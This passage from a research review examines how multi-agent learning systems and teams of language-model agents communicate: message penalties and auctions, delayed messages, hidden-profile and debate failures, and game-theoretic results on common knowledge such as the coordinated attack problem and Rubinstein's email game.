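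In a version of the game with four predators and a barrier that blocked movement and weakened signals, CLOVER needed 19.7 steps to finish. QMIX, a standard method without messages, took 25.0, and QMIX with TarMAC's messages added took 43.0. For the TarMAC agents, messages that arrived unreliably were worse than none. CLOVER's advantage comes both from choosing when not to send messages and from a training method that considers which messages got through when assigning credit to each agent.

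Where the channel itself gives agents no reason to be quiet, designers can add a penalty for each message. Zuo and colleagues compared penalties with their own method, MUTE, giving every method the same number of training steps. Two of the tasks were StarCraft battles, and in the third, called Hallway, agents had to reach set positions at the same moment. The table gives the share of games won and the share of possible messages sent:

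| Training method | One scout, ten attackers | One scout, two attackers | Hallway |
|---|---|---|---|
| No empty message, no penalty | 87% won, 97% sent | 86% won, 98% sent | 100% won, 100% sent |
| Empty message, no penalty | 89% won, 93% sent | 83% won, 94% sent | 100% won, 98% sent |
| Penalty only | 44% won, 9% sent | 79% won, 41% sent | 100% won, 56% sent |
| Penalty and empty message | 67% won, 26% sent | 83% won, 34% sent | 100% won, 43% sent |
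| MUTE | 77% won, 6% sent | 81% won, 23% sent | 97% won, 2% sent |

The penalties reduced communication, but on the first map they also removed messages the team needed. An agent receives a penalty immediately each time it sends a message, while the benefit of a good message comes later, goes to the whole team and depends on what the receivers do. Early in training, when receivers still misread most messages, the penalty may be the only clear feedback an agent gets, so it can learn to stay silent before it learns to send anything useful.

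MUTE avoids this by separating the two lessons. The agents first train for 2 million steps with free communication. Over the next half a million steps, a second network learns to estimate what each message is worth:

value of message i = Q(teammates act with message i) − Q(teammates act without it)

Q is the team's expected future reward. The sender's action stays the same in both terms, and only its teammates choose again. This counterfactual comparison gives each message separate credit, which a reward shared by the whole team cannot do. It also identifies messages that make a teammate's behaviour worse. Earlier methods that favoured any message with a strong influence on the receiver would have kept these messages.

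In the last 1.5 million steps, MUTE gradually shrinks messages worth less than a running average. An "anchoring" term keeps each agent's estimates of its own actions close to what they were before the cuts. Without this term, the win rate in one battle fell from about 95 per cent to below 30. Removing messages at random instead of by value also made a team win far less often. However, if two agents report the same fact, each report looks worthless because the other conveys the same information. Zuo and colleagues argue that the combined training objective keeps exactly one of the two, but they concede that the estimates of message value may miss more complicated interactions among messages.

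Across ten tasks, MUTE cut communication by at least 75 per cent, and usually by more than 90. On the map with ten attackers, however, it won only 77 per cent of games, compared with 87 to 89 per cent for teams with free messages.

Penalising communication does not always reduce task success. *Bandwidth-Efficient Multi-Agent Communication through Information Bottleneck and Vector Quantization* (2026) combined a penalty for using the channel with a separate training penalty that pushed agents towards a communication budget. Together they cut traffic from 2,891 to 800 bits per episode, while the success rate rose slightly, from 35.2 to 38.8 per cent. Either penalty alone left traffic above 1,000 bits.

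### When the price is too high

A stricter threshold for keeping messages does more harm when the team needs its messages more. When Zuo and colleagues doubled MUTE's threshold, communication stopped completely on three of the ten tasks. In one StarCraft battle with ten units on each side, the win rate fell only from 55 to 54 per cent. On the map with one scout and ten attackers, it fell from 74 to 39 per cent.

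Liu and Xia (2026), in *Monitoring One Channel Is Not Communication Control*, tested a penalty for sending messages that was larger than any reward a message could bring. In their game, a sender sees which of four targets is correct and can send a symbol or stay silent. The receiver then guesses the target, and a right answer earns the pair 1 point. Guessing blindly succeeds a quarter of the time. Pairs first trained for 3,000 updates with no penalty. Liu and Xia then deducted 1.10 points from some pairs for each message, whether or not the answer was right.

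After further training, the policies penalised for communicating were completely silent in 18 of 20 runs, and their receivers did about as well as chance. Pairs without the penalty still answered correctly 94 per cent of the time. The pair had learned a working code before the penalty began in only 16 of the runs, so some of the silent pairs may have had little useful communication to lose.

Silence was the best choice for the charged pairs. A perfect code needs messages for only three of the four targets, since silence can stand for the fourth. At 1.10 points per message, the charges for this code average 0.825 points per game, but it gains only 0.75. The two policies that were not silent kept sending about half the time, losing about 0.55 points per game to charges for a gain of at most 0.5. Charges that exceeded the gain from communicating therefore did not reliably end communication within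 the training the pairs received.

A penalty larger than the value of every message cannot teach agents to be selective, because sending any message then lowers their reward. If a penalty of 1.10 reflected the real resources a message uses, silence would still be the right result. But a designer who uses a penalty only to discourage useless messages has to set it above their value and below the value of useful ones, and those values are unknown before the agents have learned to communicate.

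### Messages that arrive late

Most of these methods assume that messages arrive immediately, but a late message may still be useful. "The valve is on the second floor" remains true for a long time, whereas "I am in the stairwell" may be wrong within seconds. Gao, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Communication Gain and Delay Cost Under Cross-Timestep Delays*, score a delayed message by comparing it with two alternatives:

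score = gain over no message − λ × cost of delay

The gain is the increase in the receiver's expected reward from having the old message instead of none. The delay penalty measures how differently the receiver would act if it had the sender's current information, and λ sets the weight of that penalty. During training, a central program uses the current information to calculate both terms. After training, each agent predicts the score from what it knows and requests a message only if the prediction is positive.

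Senders also prepare for the delay by forecasting what they will observe over the next few steps and including the forecast in the message. In the experiments, messages took between one and five steps to arrive. On the StarCraft map with ten attackers, the method won 92 per cent of games with the shortest typical delays and 73 per cent with the longest, while the best competing method won 66 and 45 per cent. In a separate navigation task, removing the forecasts reduced performance more than removing any other part of the method. Forecasting beyond the longest possible delay also reduced performance, probably because errors build up with each predicted step.

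The weight on delay, λ, had to be moderate. At zero, agents ignored how stale a message was, and at very high values they stopped requesting messages that would still have helped. Gao and colleagues assume that requests arrive instantly and that no message gets lost, so coordinating over a real radio network would be harder.

### Bidding for the right to speak

Teams of language models don't need to invent a code, but every agent can produce long, plausible text on every turn. In *Cost-Effective Communication* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), agents compete for a limited number of tokens through an auction system called DALA.

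In each round, every agent drafts a message, and a trained network estimates how much it would help the team. The agent's bid is

bid = (estimated value − average value of all drafts) ÷ (spread of the values × length in tokens)

or zero if that number is negative. The auction then selects the set of messages with the highest total bids that fits within the round's token budget. Suppose the budget is 100 tokens. Agent A bids 5 for a message of 80 tokens, while B and C each bid 3 for messages of 50. B and C win, because together they bid 6 and use exactly 100 tokens.

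Each winner pays the amount by which its presence reduces the total of the others' winning bids. Without B, A's message would have won with a bid of 5. With B, the only other winner is C, with a bid of 3, so B pays the difference of 2. During training, DALA subtracts this payment from B's reward, which discourages agents from taking up space with low-value messages. Depending on the bid, an agent sends its full message, a summary, a few keywords or nothing.

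The bidding formula has some odd effects. Length counts twice, once in the bid and again against the budget. The formula also compares each draft with the average, so a below-average draft always gets a bid of zero, even if every draft in the round would have been useful.

Fan and colleagues tested DALA with a GPT-4 model from 2023 on school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and general knowledge questions (MMLU):

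| Method | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K tokens | MMLU accuracy | MMLU tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 85.4% | 3.5 million | 82.1% | 150,000 |
| Debate between agents | 90.2% | 22 million | 83.7% | 1.5 million |
| AgentPrune-R, which removes links between agents | 95.8% | 7.5 million | 84.0% | 960,000 |
| DALA | 96.2% | 6.2 million | 84.3% | 380,000 |

DALA used far fewer tokens than open debate and was more accurate. It was only slightly more accurate than AgentPrune-R, and on GSM8K it used only about 17 per cent fewer tokens. The saving on MMLU is less certain because Fan and colleagues give two totals for DALA there, 380,000 and 181,000 tokens, and the lower one better fits the averages they report elsewhere.

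Agents stayed silent more often when the token budget was smaller. With 1 million tokens for the MMLU questions, they did so 3 to 6 per cent of the time, depending on the subject. With 100,000, they stayed silent 33 to 40 per cent of the time and sent full messages at most 7 per cent of the time. Fan and colleagues describe this as learned "strategic silence", but some of it was forced, because DALA shortens or blocks messages when the budget runs low.

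The payments improved the agents' answers as well as shortening them. When Fan and colleagues removed the payments from the reward, average token use nearly doubled, from 3.22 million to 6.23 million, and accuracy fell by 6.8 percentage points on MMLU and 7.9 on GSM8K. Replacing the learned estimates of value with a simple rule, such as bidding in proportion to length, reduced accuracy even more, by 8.6 points on MMLU and 9.8 on GSM8K, although the payments were still in place.

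## Why do teams with a single goal still fail when they can talk?

Agents that share one reward have no reason to mislead each other, but they can talk at length and still reach the wrong answer. Chu and Shen trace such failures to three causes. The message format may lose information needed for the decision, which they call a failure of sufficiency. The sender may leave out the relevant fact, which is a failure of selection. Or the receiver may get the fact but misuse it, which is a failure of utilisation. They could not identify the cause from a wrong answer alone, so they built small tasks in which they could calculate the ideal answer and check which facts reached the deciding agent.

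### When the format loses information

In the connector example, two honest reports of 50 per cent left the question open, whereas exchanging the connector types settled it. Chu and Shen measure what such reports lose with logarithmic loss. A forecaster who gave probability p to what actually happened loses −ln p. A confident correct forecast loses almost nothing, a 50 per cent forecast loses ln 2, or about 0.69, and a confident wrong forecast loses far more. The information lost by reporting probabilities is

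Δ = R*(P) − R*(U) = I(Y; U | S, P)

Here Y is the correct answer, S is what all the agents know, U is their private evidence, and P is the list of probabilities they report, assuming each agent calculates its own correctly. R* is the lowest average loss anyone could achieve with S and the information in brackets. The last term, called conditional mutual information, is how much someone who already had S and the reports could still learn about Y from the private evidence. For the connectors, the best possible loss is 0.69 with the reports and zero with the connector types, so Δ is 0.69, and better reasoning by either agent would not reduce it.

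Agents can sometimes combine what they know by sharing only probabilities. Suppose a machine is as likely to be faulty as not, and a shared inspection that is right 75 per cent of the time indicates a fault, which makes the odds of a fault 3 to 1. Three agents each have a private sensor that is right 70 per cent of the time, and all three sensors also indicate a fault. Each agent combines the inspection with its own sensor and reports odds of 7 to 1. Multiplying the three reports gives 343 to 1, but this counts the inspection three times. Dividing by 3 twice removes the extra copies and leaves about 38 to 1, which is what someone with all four readings would calculate. The method works because the sensors err independently, so each reading is evidence on its own, whereas a connector type is evidence only once someone compares it with the other one.

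In the larger order-checking task, each of the three models that Chu and Shen tested got 16 fewer of the 60 answers right with pooled probabilities than with forwarded specifications. Two of the models had calculated their own probabilities exactly, so the format accounts for their whole shortfall. The formula also predicted the size of the loss to within 0.02 for the larger of the two main models in nine versions of a task that mixed independent clues with clues that worked only in combination.

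### Choosing what to send without knowing the question

Chu and Shen tested selection with a repair manual that lists error codes and whether the machine needs service for each one. One agent has the manual and another has the code. If the agent with the manual must speak first, its message has to cover every possible code, which takes a number of bits proportional to the length of the manual. If the other agent asks first, the question takes only six bits for a manual with 64 codes, and the reply takes one.

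With 64 tokens for messages, a program that sent as many entries as possible could fit seven. These included the requested entry in 29 of 100 cases, and by guessing in the rest, the team got 74 right in total. When the agent with the code asked first, the team got all 100 right. Language models that chose the entries themselves did worse than the program. The larger model sent 4.9 entries on average and the smaller one 2.8, and they included the requested entry in only 19 and 10 cases, respectively. Their instructions had suggested sending at most five entries, a cautious limit that left useful space unused.

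A similar limit caused most of the errors when agents discussed the order-checking task. The first speaker had room for all three relevant facts, but its instructions suggested sending no more than two. It often left out the required temperature, and the teams got 50 and 53 of 60 answers right. When each agent had a larger allowance and chose its facts independently, the teams got all 60 right.

Asking first was unnecessary once the manual was short enough to send. Chu and Shen wrote its yes-or-no entries as hexadecimal digits, each covering four codes, so that a 64-code manual and the question fitted into about 30 tokens. Teams using this format answered all 50 sampled cases correctly, as did teams that asked first. Asking also takes more computation, which isn't included in the message count. In the 64-token test, the question and reply together took 28 tokens to deliver, while the seven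 entries took 61, but asking required three model calls instead of one. The larger model processed about 12,200 tokens per case when the agents asked first and 4,700 when they did not.

### When everything arrives

With 1,024 codes, the full hexadecimal manual still fitted into a 256-token message. The receiver had all the information it needed, but it had to find one entry in a long string of digits. The larger model answered 22 of 25 cases correctly with a reasoning allowance of 4,096 tokens, and all 25 with 32,768. The messages were identical in both runs, so the three errors came from how the receiver used them.

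Receivers also handled missing questions badly. The smaller model sometimes sent an empty message instead of a question. In exchanges that were supposed to begin with a question, its teams made 18 errors, all after an empty message. In 17 of them, the receiver gave its guess a probability of 0 or 1, although it could have reported that it did not know which code to look up.

The tasks were synthetic, and Chu and Shen ran most of them on two mid-sized models from one family, Qwen3.5 with 9 and 27 billion parameters. A third, smaller model, Gemma, left out the question in 32 of 50 exchanges and gained nothing from the chance to ask. In most tests, agents picked facts by number and a program copied them into the message, so agents could not garble facts as they might in ordinary conversation.

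### Facts that only one member knows

The agent with the error code knew what information it was missing, but in many group decisions nobody does. Social psychologists study this problem with hidden profiles, which are tasks where the facts everyone shares favour a wrong option, while the facts scattered among individual members reveal the right one when combined. As Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026) recount in *Consilience*, human groups spend much more of their discussion on facts they all know than on facts only one of them knows, and they find the right answer less often than groups whose members all have the full information.

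Teams with a single goal can still fail partly because their members are more likely to discuss facts they all know than facts only one of them knows. If each of four people independently mentions any fact they know with probability 0.3, a fact known to all four comes up with probability 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 0.76, while a fact known to only one comes up with probability 0.3. Repetition can then make the shared facts seem more important than they are.

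Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, turned hidden profiles into a test for language models called HiddenBench. In one task, four agents must choose where to evacuate. All four know that West City, across a bridge, has hotels with supplies, and that East Town, through a tunnel, has shelter and volunteers. They also know that North Hill has only a school without privacy, and that a mudslide has blocked its walking trails. Each agent has one further fact:

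- The river is just below the bridge.
- A dam upstream is about to release water.
- A supply truck was heading for the tunnel.
- A massive fire is blocking the supply truck.

Together these facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel, which leaves the driveway to North Hill. A high river matters only to someone who also knows about the dam, so the agent that knows about the river has little reason to mention it. As with the connectors, the facts matter only in combination, but here the agents also don't know that their information differs.

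Li and colleagues ran three such tasks with human groups and with groups of GPT-4.1 agents. People chose correctly 12.5 per cent of the time before discussion and 38.5 per cent after it, compared with 60.4 per cent for people who had all the facts from the start. The GPT-4.1 agents were better than people at using complete information, choosing correctly 73.3 per cent of the time when they had all the facts, but they were worse at assembling it through discussion, which raised their accuracy from 0.8 to 23.3 per cent.

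The full benchmark has 65 tasks, 57 of them written by GPT-4.1. Li and colleagues kept only tasks that GPT-4.1 could usually solve with all the facts and rarely without them. Across 15 models, groups scored 30.1 per cent after discussion, while single agents with full information scored 80.7 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest group score, at 67.1 per cent. Models that solved the tasks well alone did not reliably do well in groups, and several versions of GPT-5 did no better than much smaller models.

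The tested models belong to the GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 generation, but the gap also appears in a newer model. Babu and colleagues found that DeepSeek-v4-Pro, a 2026 model, scored 43.1 per cent when agents took turns speaking and 95.4 per cent when each agent had all the facts.

### Getting the facts onto the table

To find out where the groups went wrong, Li and colleagues changed how the agents talked on 18 of the tasks:

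| Form of discussion | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| An extra agent summarises each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Agents exchange facts, then decide | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Every agent reveals all its facts at the start | 92.6% | 98.2% |

Agents that received the facts nearly always used them well, so the main failure was in choosing which facts to share. Pynadath and Tambe proved that sharing everything is optimal when messages are free, and this suits tasks where each agent has only a few short facts. Agents that have each read hundreds of documents would have to choose what to share.

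The exchange format is less demanding for the agents. For two rounds, each agent states one or two relevant facts and gives a reason the leading option might be wrong. Each then sums up the evidence and votes. Nobody tells the agents that their information differs.

Asking agents to be open worked less well. In tests with GPT-4.1 on three tasks, telling agents to share everything they knew raised accuracy to 46.7 per cent, and telling them that others might have different facts raised it to 36.7 per cent. Longer discussions did not help, since accuracy peaked at 23.3 per cent after 15 rounds and fell to 13.3 per cent after 20. Discussion also seemed to help less in larger groups, raising accuracy by 35 percentage points in groups of three and by less than one point in groups of seven. However, the group sizes were tested on different tasks, and most sizes had only five to seven tasks.

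Li and colleagues also told some agents to dissent. One dissenter in a group of four raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 23.3 to 49.2 per cent but cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 88.9 to 30.6 per cent. The Gemini agents were already sharing the facts on these tasks, and the dissenter disrupted this.

Babu and colleagues' system, Consilience, chooses during the discussion who should speak and what to ask for. After every message, each agent reports a probability for each option. A controller uses these reports and the transcript to estimate how uncertain and divided the group is, whether the last message added evidence or repeated old points, and whether the group is becoming confident too early. It then picks one of four requests: challenge the leading option, explain a disagreement, offer new evidence, or share facts that distinguish the options. The first two go to the agent whose view differs most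 from the group's, and the other two to the agent that has spoken least.

Across 12 models, the best version of the controller, which followed fixed rules, averaged 83 per cent on HiddenBench, compared with 26 per cent when agents took turns and about 70 per cent when every agent had all the facts but could not discuss them. Versions in which a trained network or a language model chose the requests scored lower.

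The comparison may make Consilience look somewhat better than it is. All its scores are multiples of 1/45, which suggests that Babu and colleagues scored it on 45 of the 65 tasks, whereas the other figures are consistent with the full set. They also did not compare it with Li and colleagues' much simpler exchange format. Two of their tests suggest that most of the benefit comes from getting quiet agents to contribute. Accuracy fell most when they removed the request that agents share distinguishing facts, and it fell little when the system picked at random among the requests it had classed as acceptable.

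Consilience also does a lot of work that never appears in the transcript. Before each message, it tries every possible request, has an agent draft a reply to each, and asks all the agents how that reply would change their views. With four agents and four requests, one message takes at least four drafts and 16 reports. Anyone paying by the token would have to weigh the expense against the gain in accuracy.

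### When discussion makes answers worse

Agents in a multi-agent debate usually all see the same question and the same information, so unlike agents in a hidden profile, they have no private information to share. Each agent answers, reads the others' answers and reasoning, and answers again. The majority's final answer becomes the group's answer. This process is meant to help agents catch one another's mistakes.

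Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, compared a vote before any discussion with a vote after two rounds of it. They used teams of three drawn from GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, in order from strongest to weakest on these questions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after debate for five of the ten teams:

| Team | Common sense | General knowledge | School mathematics |
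|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mistral | 44.4 → 39.4 | 33.6 → 24.4 | 43.6 → 46.4 |
| Two Llama, one Mistral | 58.2 → 50.2 | 51.8 → 43.6 | 82.6 → 75.8 |
| One of each | 66.6 → 65.4 | 57.8 → 63.4 | 86.8 → 90.2 |
| Two GPT, one Mistral | 74.6 → 72.4 | 82.8 → 80.8 | 93.4 → 93.0 |
| Three GPT | 75.6 → 74.8 | 81.4 → 82.2 | 94.0 → 94.4 |

All ten teams did worse on common-sense questions after debating, seven did worse on general knowledge, and four did worse on mathematics. Many of the changes for the stronger teams are too small to distinguish from chance, but some of the losses for weaker teams are large.

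More agents switched from a right answer to a wrong one than the other way round, and an agent was most likely to abandon a right answer when nobody else had given it. Conformity alone cannot explain the lower scores, because if two agents agree and the third joins them, debate does not change the result of the vote. The scores could fall only if some correct majorities broke up, or if teams that began with three different answers settled on a wrong one more often than the original vote would have given one.

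Wynn and colleagues also told the agents they would earn a payoff for each correct answer and should maximise it. The agents abandoned correct answers about as often as before, and in many cases more often. They already shared the same goal, and stating it more forcefully did not help them judge whose reasoning was sound.

Results are better with larger and newer models. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, ran debates among open models with 3 to 120 billion parameters. On six sets of questions, groups moved from a wrong initial majority to a right final answer in 20.7 per cent of debates, and from a right majority to a wrong answer in only 3.6 per cent. Ethical questions were the exception, with 3.3 per cent of debates moving from wrong to right and 12.3 per cent from right to wrong. When only a lone agent or a minority had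 the right answer, the group still rejected it more often than it adopted it (13.5 per cent of debates against 5.8 per cent).

Pitre and colleagues classified what went wrong in 3,211 failed debates and compared them with 500 successful ones. Reasoning errors appeared in 35 per cent of debates in both groups. But agents persisted with a wrong reading of the question in 60 per cent of failed debates and 8 per cent of successful ones, and they agreed too early in 71 per cent of failed debates and 20 per cent of successful ones. Agents also failed to recover from an error in 94.9 per cent of failed debates, though this is nearly true by definition of any debate that ends in a wrong answer.

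Teams of seven failed about as often as teams of three. A search tool made much more difference, reducing the failure rate from 74.6 to 36.4 per cent on questions that required facts from several documents. An extra agent with the same information adds an opinion but not the missing facts, which a search can find.

### How often communication is to blame

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) examined 1,642 records of seven existing multi-agent systems working on ordinary tasks, rather than on benchmarks built around communication, which naturally turn up communication failures. They sorted the failures into 14 types and attributed 32.3 per cent to breakdowns between agents, which they call inter-agent misalignment, and the rest to how the systems were designed and how they checked their results.

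Only some of the failures in that third involve messages, because the category also includes agents that drift off the task or act against their own stated reasoning. Failing to ask for clarification made up 6.8 per cent of all failures, ignoring another agent's input 1.9 per cent, and withholding information 0.8 per cent. Withholding here means leaving out something important, whether or not the agent meant to.

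The low figure for withholding seems to conflict with HiddenBench, where unspoken facts caused most of the failures. One reason may be that agents in many working systems read the same files and have little private information to withhold. Omissions are also hard to spot, because a reader of the record can see when one agent ignores another but may never notice a fact that nobody mentioned. In HiddenBench, the researchers knew which facts were missing because they had planted them.

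A fixed list of failures may also fit some systems poorly, so *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026) describes a method that builds a separate list for each system from that system's records.

### Right answers from a wrong picture

A team can also fail by answering a question correctly but ending the discussion with a false belief, which counting wrong answers misses. *Right Answers, Wrong States* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from disaster response. A team correctly answers a question about the north side of an area but still believes a false report about the east side, which does no harm until someone asks about that side.

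Wan and colleagues built a benchmark from medical cases and disaster reports. They divided the facts of each case among several agents, gave one agent misleading information, and added misleading facts to the summary all the agents could see. The misinformed agent had no aim of its own, so it could pass on a falsehood in good faith. Standard teams answered the question correctly 64.7 per cent of the time on average, but scored 43.1 per cent for reconstructing the true facts and identified the misinformed agent 14.3 per cent of the time. On one set of medical cases, GPT-5 teams answered 86.2 per cent of questions correctly but scored 33.2 per cent for reconstructing the facts.

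Some of the damage occurs even when every fact is true. Dividing such facts among GPT-4o agents lowered the reconstruction score from 88.2 to 58.0 per cent, but lowered the share of correct answers only from 94.3 to 87.8 per cent. Many questions depend on a few facts, so a team can lose much of what its members know and still answer well.

To test how the hidden errors might affect later work, Wan and colleagues took 100 medical cases in which the team had answered correctly but still held false information. They asked for a broader assessment covering the diagnosis, alternatives, immediate treatment and next steps. In 43 per cent of cases, the resulting plan was inconsistent with one based on the true facts. Some of these plans might have differed anyway, since language models seldom write the same plan twice.

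Full disclosure, which nearly solved HiddenBench, is riskier here because it spreads false facts along with true ones. Wan and colleagues' remedy, ReGround, has agents compare their private evidence and look for conflicts before they see the shared summary. It then checks each statement in the summary against the sources it now treats as reliable, and answers from the statements that pass. With GPT-5 on the same medical cases, the score for reconstructing the facts rose from 33.2 to 78.7 per cent, while correct answers rose only from 86.2 to 88.9 per cent.

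The order of these steps matters. In a separate test of ordinary discussion, agents that saw a corrupted summary before talking did worse than agents that saw it afterwards. Seeing an accurate summary early brought little benefit.

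## What do messages do for coordination, and when is common knowledge needed?

The groups in HiddenBench mostly failed because nobody mentioned the facts that mattered. Agents can also fail when they know everything about a task but not what the others are about to do. For example, two drivers who meet in a narrow lane can both see the road clearly and still swerve to the same side. An agent can help prevent this by sending a message that states its plan.

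### When one announcement is enough

In a stag hunt, each player chooses between hunting stag, which the players can catch only together, and hunting hare, which anyone can catch alone. *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou, 2026) uses a four-player version. Everyone earns 10 if all four hunt stag. A player that hunts hare earns 3 whatever the others do, and a player that hunts stag while anyone else hunts hare earns nothing. Everyone hunting stag is an equilibrium, and so is everyone hunting hare. Hunting stag has the higher expected payoff only if the chance that all three others will join is above 30 per cent. If the players decide independently, each of the others must be about 67 per cent likely to join.

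With two players and the same payoffs, one announcement can be enough for them to coordinate. Suppose Ann tells Bob that she will hunt stag. If Bob believes her, he hunts stag too, and Ann then does best by keeping her word, since she gets 10 instead of 3. Game theorists call such an announcement self-committing. Ann also has no reason to say "stag" while planning to hunt hare, because she gets 3 from hunting hare whatever Bob does, so Bob can believe her.

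A small change to the payoffs weakens the announcement. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, used a stag hunt in which Ann earns the following:

| | Bob hunts stag | Bob hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Ann hunts stag | 5 | 0 |
| Ann hunts hare | 3 | 1 |

If Ann says she will hunt stag and Bob believes her, she does best by hunting stag. But suppose she doubts Bob and plans to hunt hare. She then earns 3 if he hunts stag and only 1 if he does not, so she wants him to hunt stag whatever she does. She would say "stag" in either case, so a wary Bob learns nothing from hearing it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a promise to cooperate is not even self-committing, because a player whose partner cooperates earns more by defecting.

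Believable announcements can help language models cooperate. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) let four models each broadcast one word before a stag hunt. Cooperation rose from 0 to 96.7 per cent in groups of four different models, and from 52.2 to 100 per cent in groups of two same-family pairs.

Madmoun and Lahlou also tested messages in a public goods game, where four players pay tokens into a pot and can then pay to punish one another. In the standard form of this game, the pot is multiplied and shared equally among the players. At a multiple of 1.6, a player gets back only 0.4 of each token it pays in, so an announcement that it will contribute is not self-committing. Messages raised contributions from 48 to 71 per cent but lowered the average payoff from 184.4 to 127.5 tokens. The researchers report that agents that announced cooperation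 became targets for exploitation and punishment. At a multiple of 4, a player gets back every token it pays in, so it loses nothing by contributing. Messages then raised contributions from 55 to 100 per cent and payoffs from 457.9 to 480 tokens.

### Shared knowledge and common knowledge

Bob may believe Ann's announcement and still hesitate if he is unsure that she knows he heard it. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, set out several levels of knowledge that a group can have. A group has distributed knowledge of a fact if someone who combined everything the members know could work it out, as in a hidden profile. A fact is shared, or mutual, knowledge if every member knows it. Write this as E(φ) for a fact φ. Then E²(φ) means that everyone knows that everyone knows φ, and common knowledge requires every level at once:

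C(φ) = E(φ) and E²(φ) and E³(φ) and so on without end

A puzzle about muddy children shows why the higher levels matter. Alice and Bob both have mud on their foreheads, and each can see the other's forehead but not their own. Their father says, "At least one of you has mud on your head." Both children already knew this, but before he spoke, Alice did not know that Bob knew it, because she thought she might be clean, in which case Bob would have seen no mud.

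The father now asks whether either child can prove that they are muddy, and both say no. Alice reasons that if she were clean, Bob would have seen no mud and said yes, so she must be muddy. Bob reasons the same way, and both say yes when their father asks again. If he had told each child privately instead, neither could have worked it out.

With k muddy children, the puzzle needs only k levels of knowledge. Some tasks need all of them.

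### The coordinated attack problem

Two generals are camped on hills on either side of an enemy. They win if they attack together, but either would lose badly by attacking alone. They can communicate only by a messenger who may be captured. One general sends "attack at dawn" but does not know whether it arrived, so he wants a confirmation. The other general sends one but does not know whether it arrived, so she wants a confirmation too.

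No number of confirmations is enough. Suppose a plan guaranteed that neither general would ever attack alone, and take the case in which they attack after exchanging the fewest messages. The sender of the last message cannot tell whether it arrived, so he attacks either way. The receiver must therefore also attack without it, or the sender would attack alone. But then the generals attack after one fewer message, which contradicts the assumption that they had used the fewest. The only way to avoid this contradiction is for them to attack without any messages, which *A computer scientist looks at game theory* rules out by assuming that the generals have no plan to attack before they start communicating.

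The computer scientist Jim Gray formalised the problem in 1978. According to *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack* (2026), it was the first problem in distributed computing to be proved unsolvable. Halpern and Moses later explained the result in terms of knowledge. They proved that whenever the generals attack under a correct plan, it must be common knowledge that they are attacking. They also proved that when messages may fail to arrive, nothing can become common knowledge unless it would have done so without any messages (*Common knowledge revisited*).

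### The electronic mail game

Unlike the generals, who demand certainty, real agents usually accept some risk. In 1989 the economist Ariel Rubinstein showed that a similar problem can arise even for players who only want the highest expected payoff. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (Liang, 2022) gives the full proof, which the following numbers illustrate.

Two agents each choose whether to go or stay. Conditions are good with probability 0.4 and bad with probability 0.6. In good conditions each agent earns 1 if both go, and in bad conditions each earns 1 if both stay. An agent that goes while the other stays loses 2. All other payoffs are 0.

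Only the first agent sees the conditions. If they are good, its computer automatically emails the second agent's computer, which automatically confirms. The first computer then confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each email has a 0.01 probability of being lost, and the exchange ends when one is. Each agent knows only how many emails its own computer has sent.

Assume that the first agent stays when conditions are bad. The argument then runs as follows:

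1. The second agent has received nothing. Either conditions are bad, which has probability 0.6, or they are good and the first email went missing, which has probability 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.004. Conditions are therefore almost certainly bad. Going would lose nearly 2 on average, so the second agent stays.
2. The first agent has sent one email and received no reply. Its email went missing with probability 0.01, or it arrived and the reply went missing, with probability 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099. The chance that its own email went missing is 0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.0099) = 1 ÷ (2 − 0.01), or about 0.503. In that case the second agent has received nothing and stays, by step 1. Going therefore earns at most 0.503 × (−2) + 0.497 × 1, or about −0.51. Staying earns 0, so the first agent stays.
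3. The second agent has received one email, confirmed it and heard nothing more. There is again a chance of about 0.503 that its own email went missing. In that case the first agent is in the position described in step 2 and stays, so the second agent stays as well.

The same reasoning applies after any number of emails. When conditions are good, the computers send 100 emails on average before one goes missing, yet both agents stay. A more reliable network makes no difference. If only one email in a million went missing, an agent without a reply would put the chance that its own email was lost at 0.50000025, still over half.

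The result depends on the payoffs. If going alone lost only 0.5, the first agent could go after sending one email, provided the second agent goes once it receives it. Its expected payoff would be about 0.25 instead of −0.51. The argument works in Rubinstein's game because going alone loses more than going together gains.

Liang also presents a weaker standard, common p-belief, which replaces "knows" at every level with "believes with probability at least p". In the example with a loss of 2, going is worthwhile only if the other agent is more than two-thirds likely to go. But no number of emails can raise common belief that conditions are good above about 0.497, because at some level there is always an agent whose last email may have been lost.

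### How people coordinate anyway

People regularly coordinate over unreliable channels. *Modeling Human Ad Hoc Coordination* (Krafft, Baker and colleagues, 2016) studies how they do this, using data from a 2014 experiment by Thomas and colleagues. Participants imagined themselves as a butcher or a baker. Each could earn 1 by working alone, or the two could make hot dogs together and earn 1.1 each on a day with good prices. Either one earned nothing by trying to make hot dogs without the other.

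All the participants learned that the day's price was good, but they learned different things about what the other merchant knew:

- A messenger could tell them nothing about the other merchant's knowledge.
- A messenger told them that the other merchant knew the price but did not know that they knew it.
- A messenger was about to tell the other merchant the price, and that they knew it too. The other merchant would not learn that they knew of this visit.
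- A loudspeaker announced the price to everyone.

Participants were least likely to try hot dogs when they had no information about the other merchant and most likely after the loudspeaker announcement. Rates in the second and third conditions were similar and fell between these extremes, although the third gave the merchants one more level of knowledge.

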